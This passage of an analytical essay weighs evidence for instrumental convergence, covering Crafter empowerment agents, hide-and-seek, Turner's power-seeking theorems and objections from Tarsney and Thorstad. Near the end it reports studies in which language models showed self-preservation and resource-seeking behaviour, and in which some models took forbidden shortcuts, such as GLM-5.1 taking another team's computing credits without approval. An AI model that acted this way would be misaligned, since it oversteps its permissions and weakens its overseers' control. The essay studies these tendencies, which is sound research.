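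Ji and colleagues trained two policies together. The first learned skills whose results another network could tell apart. The second was rewarded with an estimate of empowerment and learned to reach states from which those skills had the most distinct results. In each Crafter game, the second policy played the first 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill took over for up to 900 more.

After a billion steps of training, the agents typically completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The best earlier method that rewarded exploration without using the game's score completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In one recorded game, the policy that sought empowerment collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills started from that point and together made a pickaxe, collected stone and built a furnace.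 The agents also learned to fight or avoid enemies and built simple shelters out of plants and crafting tables.

### Influence over what?

Agents that sought more options gathered resources, since resources provide them. This looks like instrumental convergence, but the designers had chosen which kinds of influence would count. In Crafter, they counted only influence over the agent's inventory, measured by 12 numbers for the materials and tools it held. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise show its control by, for example, lowering its own health.

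An agent could earn the reward only through control over materials and tools, so the reward was bound to favour gathering some, even though it didn't give a fixed amount for each piece of wood, as OpenAI Five's reward did for gold. It might even have favoured stockpiling. An agent with ten pieces of wood that it can use up one at a time can choose to have any of eleven amounts, from none to ten, even if most of them are no use in the game. Ji and colleagues report achievements, which count what the agent has done, not how much it holds, so their results don't show whether it hoarded.

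In another of their experiments, the choice of variables changed where a simulated ant went in a closed arena with a ball. When the reward was based on the ant's influence over everything, including its own position and joints, the ant walked to the central area, where it could go in any direction. It walked to the ball only when the reward was based on its influence over the ball's position alone.

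Baker and colleagues had found something similar in their physical world when they rewarded agents for reaching rarely encountered situations. The agents moved boxes most when only the boxes' positions determined whether a situation was rare, and much less when more features of the world were included.

The Crafter agents' achievements did not always rise with their measured influence. Agents given a variant of the reward that encouraged more exploration reached over nine achievements, but the variant's forecasts were no longer valid estimates of empowerment. Agents given another variant also scored well while its estimate of empowerment collapsed. So some of the gathering may have come from exploration rather than seeking influence.

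### What each reward left in place

None of these agents received a reward simply for holding an object, but their rewards differed in how close they came to one:

| Experiment | What still earned reward | How the objects helped | Test with useless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Each chest needed a key | Yes, and the agents kept collecting |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden, or seeing the hiders | Boxes blocked the view, and ramps and boxes gave access to forts | Not reported |
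| Crafter | Influence over the agent's own inventory | Materials and tools made more inventories possible | Not reported |

Of the three examples, hide-and-seek gives the best evidence that agents can learn to take control of objects as a means to another goal. Its reward is the least like a payment for resources, because it depends on whether a seeker can see a hider, which has no built-in connection with who controls a box. The keys are better evidence that agents can keep gathering objects when doing so is no longer useful. The Crafter agents provide less evidence about whether agents with unrelated goals seek power, because control was the goal they were given.

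Crafter would be a better test if influence were measured over something other than the inventory, such as the agent's position on the map. If the agent still gathered wood and stone, it would be because they helped it travel or survive.

Ji and colleagues made one such comparison. They describe an agent whose only reward was 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned survival skills but not more complex crafting, even though weapons and shelter might have helped it. They give no figures for what this agent collected. It may have been able to survive without tools, or it may never have discovered that they were useful.

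## Whether the rules of a game make resources valuable without any payment

A sceptic could also argue that a game's rules make resources valuable even if designers never reward agents for collecting them. The makers of Dota 2 chose to let gold buy stronger items, and the makers of StarCraft chose to let minerals produce soldiers. An agent rewarded only for winning still plays by these rules, so its gathering may show only how the game works, not how intelligent agents behave in general. LeCun and Zador say that people project their own instincts onto machines, and the sceptic could add that people also build their own struggles into games.

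A believer in instrumental convergence can accept most of this. A resource has instrumental value only because of how its surroundings work, and gold that bought nothing would have no such value. But the argument does show that one game provides little evidence for instrumental convergence. Bostrom's definition, which Tarsney quotes, requires a convergent value to help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Dota 2 covers only one situation and the goal of winning. Adding StarCraft, microRTS and Generals.io helps less than it might seem, because they all belong to a genre built around resources. How many environments and goals make resources useful remains an open question, and strategy games are a biased sample for answering it.

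The rules also don't determine what an agent will do. Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on power-seeking, illustrates this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* with a person in a hallway that has bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. The person has only a few minutes, so they can't get both, but the hallway doesn't determine which door they pick. Similarly, the rules of microRTS made harvesting necessary for producing soldiers, but agents with only the sparse reward almost never produced any.

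### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who attribute worries about AI seeking power to anthropomorphism.

In a small example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to room A, which it can never leave. The right door leads to a hallway, from which it can enter room B, C or D and then stay there forever. The agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the room where it ends up matters. The four rooms have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and each of the 24 possible orders is a different goal.

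| Room with the highest reward | Number of goals | Best door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Left |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |
| D | 6 | Right |

The right door is the better choice for three-quarters of the goals, so someone who knew nothing about the agent's goal could still guess that the agent would go right.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of rooms A and B. This turns any goal that favours the left door into one that favours the right door, so every left-door goal has a matching right-door goal. Some right-door goals have no left-door match. If room C is best, for example, the right door is still favoured after the swap. The same reasoning works for any set of rewards. When Turner and colleagues say "most" goals, they are comparing all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

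They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over goals, and the fraction converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

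Turner and colleagues apply their result to Pac-Man with its score removed. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays in one final state forever, but while he is alive it can still settle into thousands of different long-run patterns. For most goals, it is therefore better to avoid dying immediately, even though few of those goals resemble the original score.

This doesn't show that Pac-Man would eat pellets without a reward for them, and it might even suggest the opposite. Turner and colleagues say that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase immediately, because that removes options. Eating a pellet can't be undone either. They do expect far-sighted optimal agents to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as a conjecture, not as part of the theorem.

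### Why win-only games don't test the theorem

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and Dota 2 hides much of the map from each team. The main result also assumes an agent that cares about the distant future. If the agent in the example cared only about the next step, it would compare room A with the hallway itself, and a random goal would be equally likely to favour either.

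The environment must also have the right symmetry, meaning that the side with more options contains a copy of the other side, as room B is a copy of room A. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and shows that a similar tendency can arise if an agent's decision-making is retargetable, which means a change of goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. An agent that accepted the first room it found good enough could still end up on the right more often, because that side has more rooms.

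Even so, training one agent only to win does not directly test the theorem, which compares many goals in one environment. If goals were chosen at random and depended only on the result of a Dota 2 game, half would favour losing, and an agent trying to lose has little use for gold. A better experiment would keep the rules, reward each of several hundred agents for a different final arrangement of the map, and count how many farmed gold.

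Two-sided games also make one player's gain the other's loss. Tarsney points out that power need not work this way. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each then has complete power over the order without taking any from the rest. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. A zero-sum game guarantees this conflict, so we can't use one to learn how often it would arise elsewhere.

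### Options that cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney argues that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense. The argument applies to any agent that chooses whatever gives it the best expected outcome by its own goals, whether or not it learns from rewards. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

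Money or computing power could widen the range in this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a poor agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 50%, while a rich agent can raise it to 70%. Being rich is better whichever outcome the agent prefers. Gold works much like this inside Dota 2, so Tarsney's result supports the idea that agents would gather it for many goals within the game. But Tarsney calls the assumption that a resource helps with every goal an idealisation, and notes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A StarCraft player who builds extra workers can build a bigger army later but is more exposed to an early rush, so neither choice offers everything the other does.

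Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome to 50%, with the remaining three sharing the rest equally. The table shows each agent's best chance of a good outcome:

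| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but one is good | 100% | 83% |
| Only one outcome is good | 33% | 50% |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy should rule out the bad outcome, while one whose goal is hard to satisfy should improve the good outcome. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires knowing something about its goal.

Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because that ability would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be less useful for predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have many rivals and seeking power is risky. A StarCraft player who has destroyed the enemy's army comes close to absolute power within the game. Games therefore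 resemble the case where power-seeking is easiest to predict, and agents may behave differently outside them.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad objects to an earlier step, where Bostrom's definition goes from the claim that certain things would help with most goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

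Game-playing agents are a poor guide to how often agents in general forgo useful things. An agent rewarded only for winning has no competing values, so if it has learned that gold helps it win, it has every reason to collect gold. Its behaviour can't show what an agent with competing values would do.

Thorstad also challenges the counting of goals. If room A in the door example becomes ten rooms where the agent only counts sheep, then by the same method, 10 out of 13 goals favour the left door. Thorstad calls a large network of such states Dreamland. If defenders of the theorem accept this count, designers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, so counting states can't show that agents would avoid being shut down. The problem also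 arises in games. Two final positions in Dota 2 that differ only in where one creep stands are separate states, though hardly any goal would distinguish between them.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled goals reveal little about any particular agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the numbers were swapped, but could not easily have turned out that way. Training doesn't assign goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that designers try to specify good rewards but adding that this may be hard. The objection weakens the theorem as a forecast but leaves open whether resources would be useful to the agents people actually build.

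Thorstad also doubts that failures such as the maze agent's key-collecting will persist in more capable systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, about collecting keys and leaving the chests closed, its reply rejected the idea as inefficient. But a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Habits that outlast the payment

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about policy-gradient methods, that an agent rewarded for collecting gold doesn't necessarily want the gold or the reward. In these methods, the family that OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five, each reward strengthens the network computations that led to it. If someone rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and drop it in, even if the robot never thinks about the reward or values it.

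Training also favours anything that reliably accompanies the reward. If the goal is always the only red object, an agent rewarded for reaching the goal is equally rewarded for reaching red objects. In Dota 2, gold, experience and creep deaths usually occur together, so an agent rewarded for gold could learn to pursue any of them.

One commenter on the essay was sceptical, noting that developers typically use this kind of training to find policies that earn a lot of reward. The essay and the commenter can both be right. Long training tends to remove habits that greatly reduce reward, so in familiar situations an agent will act much as if it wanted the reward, and the difference should show mainly in unfamiliar ones.

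Suppose an agent that was rewarded for collecting gold keeps killing creeps after its training ends. The LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal* points out that a finished agent no longer learns from rewards. The gold rewards therefore explain only how the agent came to farm. Its farming doesn't show that it wants the rewards or understands how gold helps it win. It may be responding to the creeps, its gold total or its forecast of winning.

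An experimenter could test why an agent farms by making the creeps worthless, or by keeping the gold but removing everything it buys, provided the agent could observe the change. If the agent kept killing worthless creeps, it would be responding to the creeps themselves. If it stopped farming when gold bought nothing, its farming would depend on what gold could buy. The possibility that an agent responds to the creeps themselves also complicates LeCun and Zador's position that people set a machine's goals, because designers who choose a reward do not necessarily choose what the agent will pursue.

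### Evidence that would separate the two sides

If resources help with most goals, agents with very different goals should gather the same things. Hide-and-seek is a small example, since the hiders and seekers had opposite rewards but both learned to use boxes and ramps. However, they were competing in the same game, so the same objects mattered to both.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) moved further from games by testing a language model, OLMo-3. The study compared versions of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning with rewards that could be checked automatically. It measured how often they showed instrumental behaviour, a category that includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. The rate was 25.0% before this training, 46.1% around step 200 and 11.8% at the end, so more training towards a reward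 did not steadily make the model more power-seeking. However, resources may have been of little use for earning these rewards, so the result is weaker evidence about training in which resources help.

An agent that gathers for instrumental reasons should also stop when gathering no longer helps. AlphaGo stopped gathering territory at that point, but the maze agent kept collecting keys. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran a similar test on ten language models doing office-style computer tasks. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it helped, a difference of about 16 runs in 210. Blocking the official procedure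 raised shortcut use by 15.7 points compared with the ordinary version, which forbade the shortcut. Stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect.

This is fairly good evidence that usefulness affected the models' choices, but they took the shortcut in only 5.1% of all 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, even though the credits were equally useful to both. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such behaviour does not by itself confirm instrumental convergence.

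Gathering that carries over to new settings is harder to interpret, because habits carry over too, as the maze agent's did. A test with a resource the agent has never needed before would be more revealing. Suppose an agent trained to collect gold enters a game in which wood buys weapons and gold buys nothing. An agent acting on habit would seek gold, whereas one that had learned what resources are for would seek wood. The coding agent that traced its vanishing Civilization settlers to a food shortage did something similar, although it may already have known from human writing about the game that cities need food.
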